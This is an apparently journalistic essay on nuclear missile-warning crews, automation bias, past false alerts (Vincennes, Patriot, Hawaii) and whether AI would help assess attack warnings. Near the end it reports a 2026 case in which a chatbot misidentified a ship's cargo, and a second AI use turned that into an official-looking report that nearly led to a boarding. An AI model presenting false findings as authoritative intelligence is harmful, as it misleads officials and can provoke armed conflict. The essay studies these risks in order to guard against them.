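The best-known nuclear simulation tests the president's decision, which comes after the alert is checked. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality experience that puts participants in the president's place during an apparent attack. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals from September to December 2021.

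Weiner and Kütt used a simulation to examine which forms of retaliation people considered acceptable, and what information and advice influenced them. The simulated president has 15 minutes to decide whether to launch ground-based missiles before an attack destroys them, slightly longer than the 13 minutes between the crew's first report and the president's decision on Blair's timetable.

*Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner says the results cast doubt on how far any US president would meet basic expectations of rational decision-making when told of an incoming attack. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, which should let other researchers check that conclusion.

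The study does not measure how well a crew can verify a warning, because participants received the result of the crew's work. They had no sensor site to call and no direct display to compare with a computer's report. Students and policy professionals are also imperfect substitutes for a president. The disarmament group Global Zero helped design and pay for the project, which does not make the data wrong but is a reason for an independent team to repeat the study.

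Weiner later ran a separate survey experiment on how the wording of options affects a decision to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people chose not to launch when the list included that option. People whose list left it out could presumably have refused to choose a strike, but Weiner thinks some did not have the presence of mind to ask for an option they had not been offered. She told the magazine that people under that kind of stress lose track of what they had meant to keep in mind.

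Global Zero's list of confidence levels includes "no", which lets officers on a warning crew explicitly reject a warning, while Marsh's has only "low" and "high". If Weiner's result applies to trained officers, they should find it easier to dismiss a warning using Global Zero's list. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Recent work on alarms and AI

Operators in industrial control rooms also watch automated equipment for long periods and must then respond quickly when something goes wrong. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25.

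The researchers divided participants into four groups of 23. The first group had the ordinary alarms. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and the third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had both of these aids, plus advice from an AI system. Comparing the third and fourth groups gives an estimate of how much the AI adds to the other aids.

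In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The operator could not repair the fault from the control room but had to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes while a worker was supposed to fix it on site. In the other two scenarios, the operator had to restore the pressure in a tank after a fault in the nitrogen supply or its controls.

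Amazu and colleagues recorded how quickly participants reacted, which procedures they opened and how they dealt with the alarms. They found that some of these measures helped predict whether an operator would respond successfully. The same method would be practical for studying missile warning crews, because a computer could collect this information during exercises without anyone wearing an eye tracker.

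The experiment is less useful for judging false alarms, because all three scenarios began with a real fault, so an operator who believed every alarm could have done well. The researchers also based their ratings partly on relative speed, counting the fastest quarter of participants as "optimal", but even the fastest person in an experiment might be too slow for a three-minute deadline. With 23 people in each group, a 50 percent success rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

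A workshop held by the European Leadership Network (2026), a security research group, is a closer match in subject, though not in method. It brought together younger specialists, including military advisers, to study how human and machine biases affect each other. They used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and input from AI. Such a workshop can reveal problems that designers have not considered, but it can't provide reliable error rates for warning crews.

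### Training, teams and checklists

Skitka also tested several possible remedies for automation bias, using 144 students on the same gauges and map. Forty-eight worked alone and the others in pairs. Some received ordinary training, in which they learned that they could check the aid's instructions. Others were told that they must check every one. A third group also learned about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

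Students whose training explained automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than students given ordinary training, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84. They still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

Neither telling students that they must check nor using the word "Verify" made a reliable difference. These results suggest that adding another reminder may not fix a warning procedure. People can obey a reminder by glancing at a display without considering what it would show if the warning were false.

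The students who worked in pairs did no better than those who worked alone. Across all conditions, participants followed 54 percent of the wrong instructions. If the members of a pair had checked independently and either could have stopped a mistake, the pairs should have followed only about 29 percent (0.54²). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion about teams in a journal article. Skitka writes that automation bias also affected two-person crews of professional pilots in a related NASA study.

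The second person may have added so little because both students looked at the same screen and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Each may also have relied on the other to check. Skitka cites an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

The result for pairs isn't conclusive. With 48 crews of each size and large differences among crews, the experiment could have missed a real benefit of up to about three-quarters of an instruction out of six. Comparing displays at separate command posts is also better than putting two people at one screen, because the displays receive data by different routes. On 3 June 1980, officers had a clue from the different totals at SAC and the Pentagon, which two people at one screen would not have seen.

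Making people feel responsible for the result is another possible remedy. Mosier and colleagues tried this with some of their pilots, but it did not significantly improve performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer mistakes, though this may only mean that careful people tend to feel responsible. A warning officer who feels accountable mainly for meeting the deadline might check less.

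Checklists can help if they make people look at the evidence. A paper checklist is slower than an automated system, but it makes the pilot read the instruments. Aviation Today describes a study in which 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The magazine presents this as another case of people relying too much on automation.

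A useful checklist item would therefore require a warning crew to report an observation, such as how many launches the direct satellite display shows. If the crew only has to confirm that someone has verified the warning, it is easy to answer yes quickly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users of AI systems and more consistent display design. Consistent displays would help officers find the same information quickly at every post.

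The simulator experiments can't show whether these measures would help with an unfamiliar false alarm. Skitka told the students which sources were always right, so they only had to check them. In the computer alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could similarly rely on the direct sensor displays, and training them to check those displays was a good remedy. Petrov's false alarm, probably caused by sunlight, was different because the satellite itself reported the launches. A crew following the same checklist would have found that the sensor supported the warning.

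Skitka argued for human judgement in the cockpit, telling Aviation Today that "you cannot program for every possible contingency." Judgement may be the only protection against a signal nobody has anticipated, but the experiments provide little evidence of how well it works, because none of them tested whether people could recognise a false alarm when every instrument agreed.

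## Other alert crews who had minutes to decide

The students who followed wrong instructions in Skitka's experiments harmed nobody, but official investigators have examined three real alerts in which trained people made harmful mistakes. In 1988, the crew of an American warship mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. In 2003, American missile crews in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2018, a state employee warned the people of Hawaii of a missile that did not exist.

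### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was a cruiser with the Aegis system, which links a powerful radar to computers and displays. It was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and Iranian military aircraft. Less than eight minutes later, the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

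Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team reconstructed the events from the ship's computer tapes and the crew's testimony. Distances here are in nautical miles (1.85 km each), and altitudes come from the ship's computers.

| Minutes after detection | Distance | Altitude in feet | What happened |
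|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 2–3 | 40 to 34 | 4,000 to 6,000 | Radio warnings begin, and an operator reports an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 28 | 7,000 | The ship tells its superiors it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds his fire |
| 6–7 | 16 to 12 | 11,000 to 12,000 | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
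| 7 | 12 | 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| Nearly 8 | 8 | 13,500 | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. His crew had already tried several checks, each with a poor result.

An operator checked the airline schedule. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that the aircraft had left 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, so the operator could not easily have matched it to a listed flight.

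The same operator used "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system that sends a radio signal asking an aircraft to reply with a code. Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout, but his console briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left the console set to receive replies from around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The military code could have come from an aircraft on the runway, with the help of weather that carried radio signals unusually far.

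The ship also sent nine radio warnings, and nobody answered. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* reports that international aviation investigators found the ship had used the wrong frequency and addressed a fighter that was not there. The claim about the frequency fits the five warnings sent on the military distress frequency, but the ship sent the other four on the international one. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb to listen to the international frequency, and that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. If an attacker always ignored such calls and a busy airline crew missed them nine times in ten (an invented figure), silence would raise the odds of an attack by only 11 percent.

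About four minutes after detection, one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", correctly suspecting that the plane was a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

### The altitude nobody checked

The ship's computers showed the airliner's altitude correctly, and the airliner kept climbing until the missiles hit. But the operator responsible for passing on information about aircraft reported that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others backed him up, though Crowe was not sure they had concluded this independently. The crew later reported firing at an aircraft at 7,800 feet and 445 knots, but the computer data showed more than 12,000 feet and about 380 knots.

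Checking the aircraft's altitude would have taken seconds. The four large screens in front of the captain could not show current altitude, but smaller displays at individual consoles could. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the captain's main adviser on air threats had one of these displays directly in front of him. The adviser passed on the operator's report without looking at the display, and later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them."

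Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the error. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress becomes convinced of a story and unconsciously rejects or distorts information that contradicts it. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The gun battle was also still going on, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had sent books and equipment sliding off the desks.

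A simpler explanation, which Fogarty thought possible, is that the operator read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself. Crist's account gives this some support, because in it the operator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. As the distance fell from 11 miles to 10 and then 9, someone who mixed up the numbers would have heard 11,000 feet, 10,000 and 9,000. A mix-up doesn't explain why several people remembered 7,800 feet, though Fogarty traced one of those memories to the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

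Crist thought the false report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance and Rogers had very little time left. Fogarty was closer to Crist, concluding that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's data.

Another American ship, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat after considering its path, the lack of radar signals from it, earlier flights and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as an Iranian pilgrimage flight. The Sides was in an easier position, since the airliner was not flying towards it, but its crew never clearly warned the Vincennes of their doubts.

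Past traffic and attacks also suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf area each week, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been five months earlier. Over 20,000 airline flights had crossed since then without another confirmed attack, although Iranian fighters had threatened American ships in April. Rogers was right to find an aircraft approaching during a battle more suspicious than usual, but the base rate was a good reason to look at the altitude before firing.

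### Doubts about the inquiry

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. That judgement covers only Rogers's decision, and the crew as a whole could still have checked the threat badly. The correct altitude was available on board, and the adviser Rogers trusted to assess the aircraft could have seen it.

The screens made the vital number hard to see, although Time summed up the leaked findings in the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Rogers had also changed his crew's roles, giving the lead in air defence to an officer who also had to talk to headquarters by radio. Crist wrote that Rogers had put an inexperienced officer in the usual air defence position, which removed a second check on the reports.

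Dotterway's 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, offered an explanation based on organisation and context. According to the abstract on The Black Vault, a site that collects declassified documents, recent studies of the case had concentrated on stress. The two explanations complement each other, because stress can explain why one operator made a mistake and the crew's organisation helps explain why nobody caught it.

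The investigators were not fully independent either. Crist, whose command was responsible for American forces in the Gulf, chose Fogarty from his own staff. Crowe reviewed the report after giving the public a false account of the event. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said that the aircraft was diving, flying unusually fast and outside its normal air corridor.

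The report also records that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the gun battle, although its warnings to the airliner said it was in international waters. Fogarty's published opinions do not discuss this. It matters more for assigning blame than for explaining the altitude error.

Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that nobody would be disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A memo in another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report says that an administrative censure Crist had reported should be withdrawn. But Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Despite these objections, the basic timeline is trustworthy because the tapes recorded the altitude independently of anyone's memory.

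### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three people. Another American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18 percent of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two of these eleven shootdowns.

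The best public account of one of these mistakes is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals) coming straight towards them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

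The computer's programmers had based its rules on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made the rules so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British board thought the rules should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. With tighter rules, though, the computer might miss a missile of an unexpected type.

The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general types of threat but had little preparation for spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". MIT Technology Review explains that their screens showed the computer's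 conclusions as icons, which did not make independent judgement easier.

Some of the battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. As a result, they lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado.

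IFF failed in two ways. The battery had not loaded the codes for one type of query, perhaps because of its poor connections. It could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without the crew being able to see it. The missing codes were a weakness, but loading them might not have saved the aircraft if the power failure had disabled both types of reply.

American investigators put less emphasis on the system. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command blamed the aircraft's IFF failure and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board largely agreed about the crew but thought the procedures themselves had contributed to the accident.

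A Defense Science Board task force (2005) later reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. According to SpaceNews, the task force found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and a failure to combine data from different sensors. This was a known weakness, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

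Waiting might have prevented the British deaths. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. On the Vincennes, Rogers waited roughly 80 seconds (estimated from the aircraft's speed) after the aircraft reached 20 miles, but this did not help him because the reports he received became less accurate during that time.

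### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

The alert in Hawaii began with a drill. The state's emergency management agency had been practising for a ballistic missile attack, often without telling its warning officers beforehand. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, investigated and said that the midnight shift had completed one drill that morning when its supervisor decided to run another without notice.

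The drill used the words "This is not a drill". The FCC later recommended that emergency workers stop using the phrase in exercises, according to Connecticut Public's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). One employee sent a real warning to phones and broadcasters across Hawaii. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the FCC's conclusion that he believed the threat was real and had missed or misunderstood the instruction that it was a test. Next TV's *FCC* reports that preliminary investigators could not tell whether he was mistaken or had known it was a drill and sent the alert inadvertently.

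The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018) gives the state's timeline.

| Time | What happened | Minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | The false alert goes out | 0 |
| 8:10 | Officials get it on their own phones and start cancelling it | 3 |
| 8:19 | Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, posts that it is false | 12 |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a denial on Facebook and Twitter | 13 |
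| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system | 38 |

Officials therefore seem to have known within about three minutes that they had sent the alert in error. They took another ten minutes to tell the public on social media, and 25 more to send a correction through the alert system itself. The 38-minute figure measures how long the full correction took and is a poor guide to how quickly anyone discovered the mistake.

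According to the Congressional Research Service, the Hawaii National Guard reportedly contacted US Pacific Command, which confirmed that there had been no launch. Gabbard confirmed with the National Guard that there was no threat before posting her message.

The delay came partly from a lack of preparation. Next TV reported that the FCC found Hawaii had no plan for correcting a false alert. State investigators blamed weak management controls, poor software design and human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

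### What carries over to nuclear warning

The deadlines are similar, but the crews had different powers.

| Crew | Time to decide | What it could do | Review before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | Shoot down an aircraft | A superior agreed, without data of his own |
| Patriot battery | About 1 minute | Shoot down an aircraft or missile | None required in self-defence |
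| Hawaii agency | No comparable deadline | Alert the public | Too weak to stop the message |
| Nuclear warning crew | About 3 minutes, according to Blair | Report its confidence in a warning | Other command posts, senior officers and the president |

A nuclear warning crew cannot launch anything, so one mistaken report is less likely to cause immediate deaths than a mistake by a Patriot crew. The warning crew can also report low confidence and keep checking, whereas Rogers and the Patriot crew thought they might die if they waited. A warning crew's mistake could contribute to a far worse disaster, but several people would have a chance to catch it first.

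People who check a crew's conclusion need their own information. The American commander in Bahrain approved Rogers's plan to fire and told him to warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification. A president who hears only the crew's conclusion is in a similar position. SAC's officers could check the warning much better in 1980 because they had direct satellite displays.

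The Vincennes also shows that correct data in the room may not reach the person making the decision. In 1979 and 1980, warning officers could see the sensor reports and quickly noticed the contradiction. On the ship, the large screens did not show altitude, and Rogers relied on what people told him. Crowe wanted those screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The equivalent for a missile warning would be a prominent display of how many launches each working sensor has detected.

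In both shootdowns, a missing reply was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile. A reply to an IFF query can help show that an aircraft is friendly, but silence may only mean that its equipment has failed. The nearest equivalent for a nuclear crew is an empty radar screen at minute 4.

Expectations would probably affect a nuclear crew differently from the Vincennes crew, which had been warned of an imminent attack and was already in a fight. A nuclear crew would be in a similar position only in a severe crisis. In peacetime it expects no attack, so scenario fulfilment would be more likely to make it explain away a real one.

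The delay in Hawaii resembles the one on 3 June 1980, when NORAD took half an hour to dismiss a warning that officers had doubted almost at once. A crew needs a prepared way to withdraw a warning as well as to raise one, and the withdrawal should reach everyone who received the warning.

These error rates do not give a fair estimate of how often a nuclear warning crew would be wrong. Patriot's 18 percent is the share of firings that hit friendly aircraft, and it leaves out all the aircraft that crews correctly left alone. The Gulf inquiry likewise examined one disaster in an area with more than 1,000 airline flights a week. Investigators studied these events because they ended badly, while every nuclear false alarm on record ended without a war, so combining the two groups would not give a fair estimate either.

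## Whether AI, better sensors or a later deadline would help

The Vincennes crew could have checked the aircraft's altitude in seconds, but a missile warning crew may have to wait for the evidence it needs. AI could help a crew use the evidence it has. New sensors could provide some of the missing evidence sooner, and a later deadline would let the crew wait for it.

### What crews have and what the Pentagon wants

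For decades, computers have picked out possible missile launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls today's technology "semi-automated" because machines detect and track the missiles and people interpret the results. It is not public whether crews now use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Vox asked STRATCOM for comment, and STRATCOM passed the request to the Department of Defense, which did not reply.

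The most specific public example is machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, according to Agahi. To help identify false missile tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi does not say whether crews ever received the software.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a more ambitious project, which was still a request for bids in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and displays the result within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. The software would produce alerts with confidence scores. People could review these alerts, or the software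 could send them straight into "automated workflows". The request covers space and missile threats in general, so it doesn't show that a nuclear warning crew will use the software.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that the military is also bringing AI into systems that predict launches, which officers call "left of launch". This evidence shows what the military hopes to do more clearly than what its crews use. Such a prediction would be even harder to verify than a launch, because the crew would have no rocket plume or radar track to check.

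| Use of AI | Public status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking launches by computer | In use, though how much of it is machine learning is unknown |
| Removing false missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
| Combining sensor data and intelligence within seconds | The Pentagon has asked for bids |
| Predicting a launch before it happens | Suggested by documents and contracts |
| Deciding to launch | No sign that any country is building it, according to Vox |

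ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former US officials, describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. The phrase could cover anything from office software to sensor processing. Even less is public about other countries' use of AI. The Soviet Union built its "Dead Hand" system, also called Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. The system did not need AI, and it is not evidence that Russia uses AI to check warnings.

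A government might still want to automate the launch decision to make its nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that this could work because a leader who had handed the decision to a machine could not back down. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* summarises their experiment with more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens. In the scenario, Russia attacked Estonia and threatened NATO with a nuclear strike if the alliance intervened. The members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence when a machine controlled the threat. Most participants did not change their minds. However, the same loss of human control that made the threat convincing would leave no crew to dismiss a false alarm.

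### What AI could do in the assessment window

Computers already compare a suspected launch with the signatures of earlier ones. A simple program can do this by adding up the squared differences between the two signals,

*D* = Σ (*s*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²,

where *s*ᵢ is the new signal's brightness at moment *i* and *m*ᵢ is the brightness an earlier launch produced at the same point. A small *D* means a close match. A machine-learning program can weigh many more features together, such as how the brightness changes when one rocket stage burns out and the next ignites. Sunlight on a cloud has no stages, so a few more seconds of data could separate the two.

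Agahi also suggests using AI to find faulty sensors by looking for unusual patterns in their readings. This could help a crew dismiss a warning quickly, but unusual readings can be correct. A program trained only on normal readings would also flag readings from a real nuclear attack as abnormal, so the crew would still have to find out what caused them.

Ordinary software would be enough to catch some contradictions between displays and sensors. On 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed 200 missiles when the sensors had detected none. A single rule could catch this by warning the crew whenever the display shows more missiles than the sensors have reported. Engineers can test this rule against every possible pair of missile counts, which they can't do with a program that has learned thousands of patterns.

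If comparing displays by hand took a minute and software did it in five seconds, the crew would save almost a third of the three minutes Blair allows. They could use that time to phone another post or look at the original signal, but software can't make radar detect the missiles sooner.

### No attacks to learn from

Every nuclear attack warning in the historical record has been false, so a program trained on that record could score perfectly by always answering "no attack", but it would then miss the first real attack.

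AI has many more examples to learn from for some parts of the job than for others. Sensors have recorded many real rockets during missile tests, space launches and recent wars, so a program can learn to tell a rocket from a reflection. It can also learn to estimate a flight path, because the sensors can usually track where the missile went. But it has no examples of an attempt to destroy American missiles in their silos or to kill the president. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a genuine threat, which requires understanding politics and military plans.

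Engineers can train the program on simulated attacks, but it will then learn what the engineers expect an attack to look like. A program trained only on massive simulated attacks might reject a small real one, just as Petrov's training made him doubt a warning of five missiles.

A program trained on data from calm years may also make mistakes in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, an adversary might move its missiles out of their bases, hold exercises and jam sensors. A program could wrongly classify this activity as preparation for an attack because its training data never included so much of it, or miss a real attack among so many unusual signals.

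Testing would be slow even for false alarms, which are common. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program wrongly supports fewer than one in 1,000 false alarms, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent false alarms without a mistake. Collecting that many would take nearly 12 years at the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year. Old recordings could shorten this, but a major change to the software or sensors would make some results out of date. Engineers would also learn little about how the program would handle a new cause of false alarms, as the moon was when the Thule radar began operating.

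### Fewer errors or better-hidden ones

AI could help where the work is repetitive and examples are plentiful. If it removed nine in ten false alerts, 255 possible threats a year would fall to about 25. Crews would have more time for each alert, and they might take alerts more seriously if most were not obviously harmless. But if it also removed one real attack in a hundred, nobody would look at that attack until another sensor detected it. A safer design would move doubtful alerts lower on the screen instead of hiding them.

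An officer who sees a confidence score of "92 percent" cannot tell whether it comes from two satellites, from one satellite and a report of enemy troop movements, or from a mistake in the training data. The score may also lead officers to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier probability example, the chance of a real attack in calm conditions was 0.1 percent with one extra source and 11 percent with two independent ones. If a second satellite supports a warning and an AI program using that satellite's data rates the launch as genuine, a crew that counts them as two independent sources would believe the chance is 11 percent when it is still about 0.1 percent.

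Combining data can also create a common-cause failure. If satellite and radar data both pass through one program before anyone sees them, a flaw in that program can make them falsely agree. Using the same program at every command post would weaken the comparison between posts and give an intruder a single target. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that its speed and opacity leave more room for human error. Even a familiar weakness would be serious for a warning crew if it affected every display at once.

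The pilots and students in the automation experiments often followed a computer's wrong advice when better evidence was available. A program might therefore help a crew more by directing attention to evidence than by giving an answer. For example, it could report that a second satellite should be detecting the launch but is not. An officer could check that report, whereas a message such as "False alarm, 97 percent" could encourage the officer to agree without checking. The crew would still need displays of sensor data that had not passed through the AI.

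Slovic and Lin (2026) are worried about leaders as well as crews. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they warn that current AI could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Too much information is probably a greater danger for a president than for a crew, which has little sensor evidence to work with before radar reports. A president on a conference call could receive AI summaries of the attack, the enemy's intentions and the possible responses all at once. AI that worked well at NORAD could therefore still make the president's decision harder.

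AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) is more sceptical about the popular fear of AI starting a war, which it traces from universities to US–China summits. Both this article and Slovic and Lin's focus on human decisions, although their titles seem to contradict each other. An officer can do harm by believing an AI's wrong assessment, even if the AI controls no weapons.

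### A false report about a Chinese ship

A recent mistake outside nuclear warning shows how late people may check AI's work. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article reprinted by nuclear-news, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the article, American forces prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and military planes in the air.

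Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

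The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. It put the mistake in a format that officers normally trust, so readers had little reason to ask how the analyst had identified the cargo. Thorne writes in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that a chatbot's error gains "an authority it never earned" when someone repackages it as an official report. In missile warning, the equivalent would be an AI's guess displayed in the same form as a sensor detection.

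Officials had far more time with the ship than they would with a missile. They could go back to the report while the operation was still being prepared, and could have called off the boarding party. A warning crew that found the source of a mistake at the equivalent stage might be too late to stop a launch.

The story rests on unnamed sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. A chatbot that reads shipping documents is a different tool from a program that classifies infrared signals, so the case is not evidence of how accurate such a program would be. It does show a failure of procedure. CNN's sources said the military had no single standard for verifying these tools' output, and one said such errors were not isolated incidents.

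Agahi uses another case from the same war, the American strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. The case is weaker evidence against AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes a former official named Shanahan, who sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. If these accounts are right, the strike shows the danger of careless checking, with or without AI.

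### What promises of human control cover

Governments often answer worries about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of conference slides, asks how far this extends. The promise clearly covers the decision to launch, but Lin asks whether it also covers the assessment of early-warning information. One slide poses the problem bluntly: "What if POTUS is being informed only by screens driven by GPT?" (POTUS is the president of the United States, and GPT is a family of AI language models.)

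| Promise or law | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US human-control pledge | A person in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | What that person must check |
| Joint position of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Who or what assesses the warning |
| US defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision | How officers verify an attack before the decision |

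The American pledge, which Vox quotes, goes furthest because it includes the word "informing". A crew's provisional assessment informs the president, so a reasonable reading would require a person in that step too. But an officer who looked at an AI's score and pressed a button to accept it would also satisfy the wording, because the pledge sets no minimum review time and does not require the officer to see the original sensor data.

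The 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents only rules out letting a machine decide to launch. Chatham House suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state. That would be useful, but a president could keep full control of the decision and still rely on a false assessment. The fiscal 2025 law has the same gap because it states a policy but doesn't set a test that a warning system must pass.

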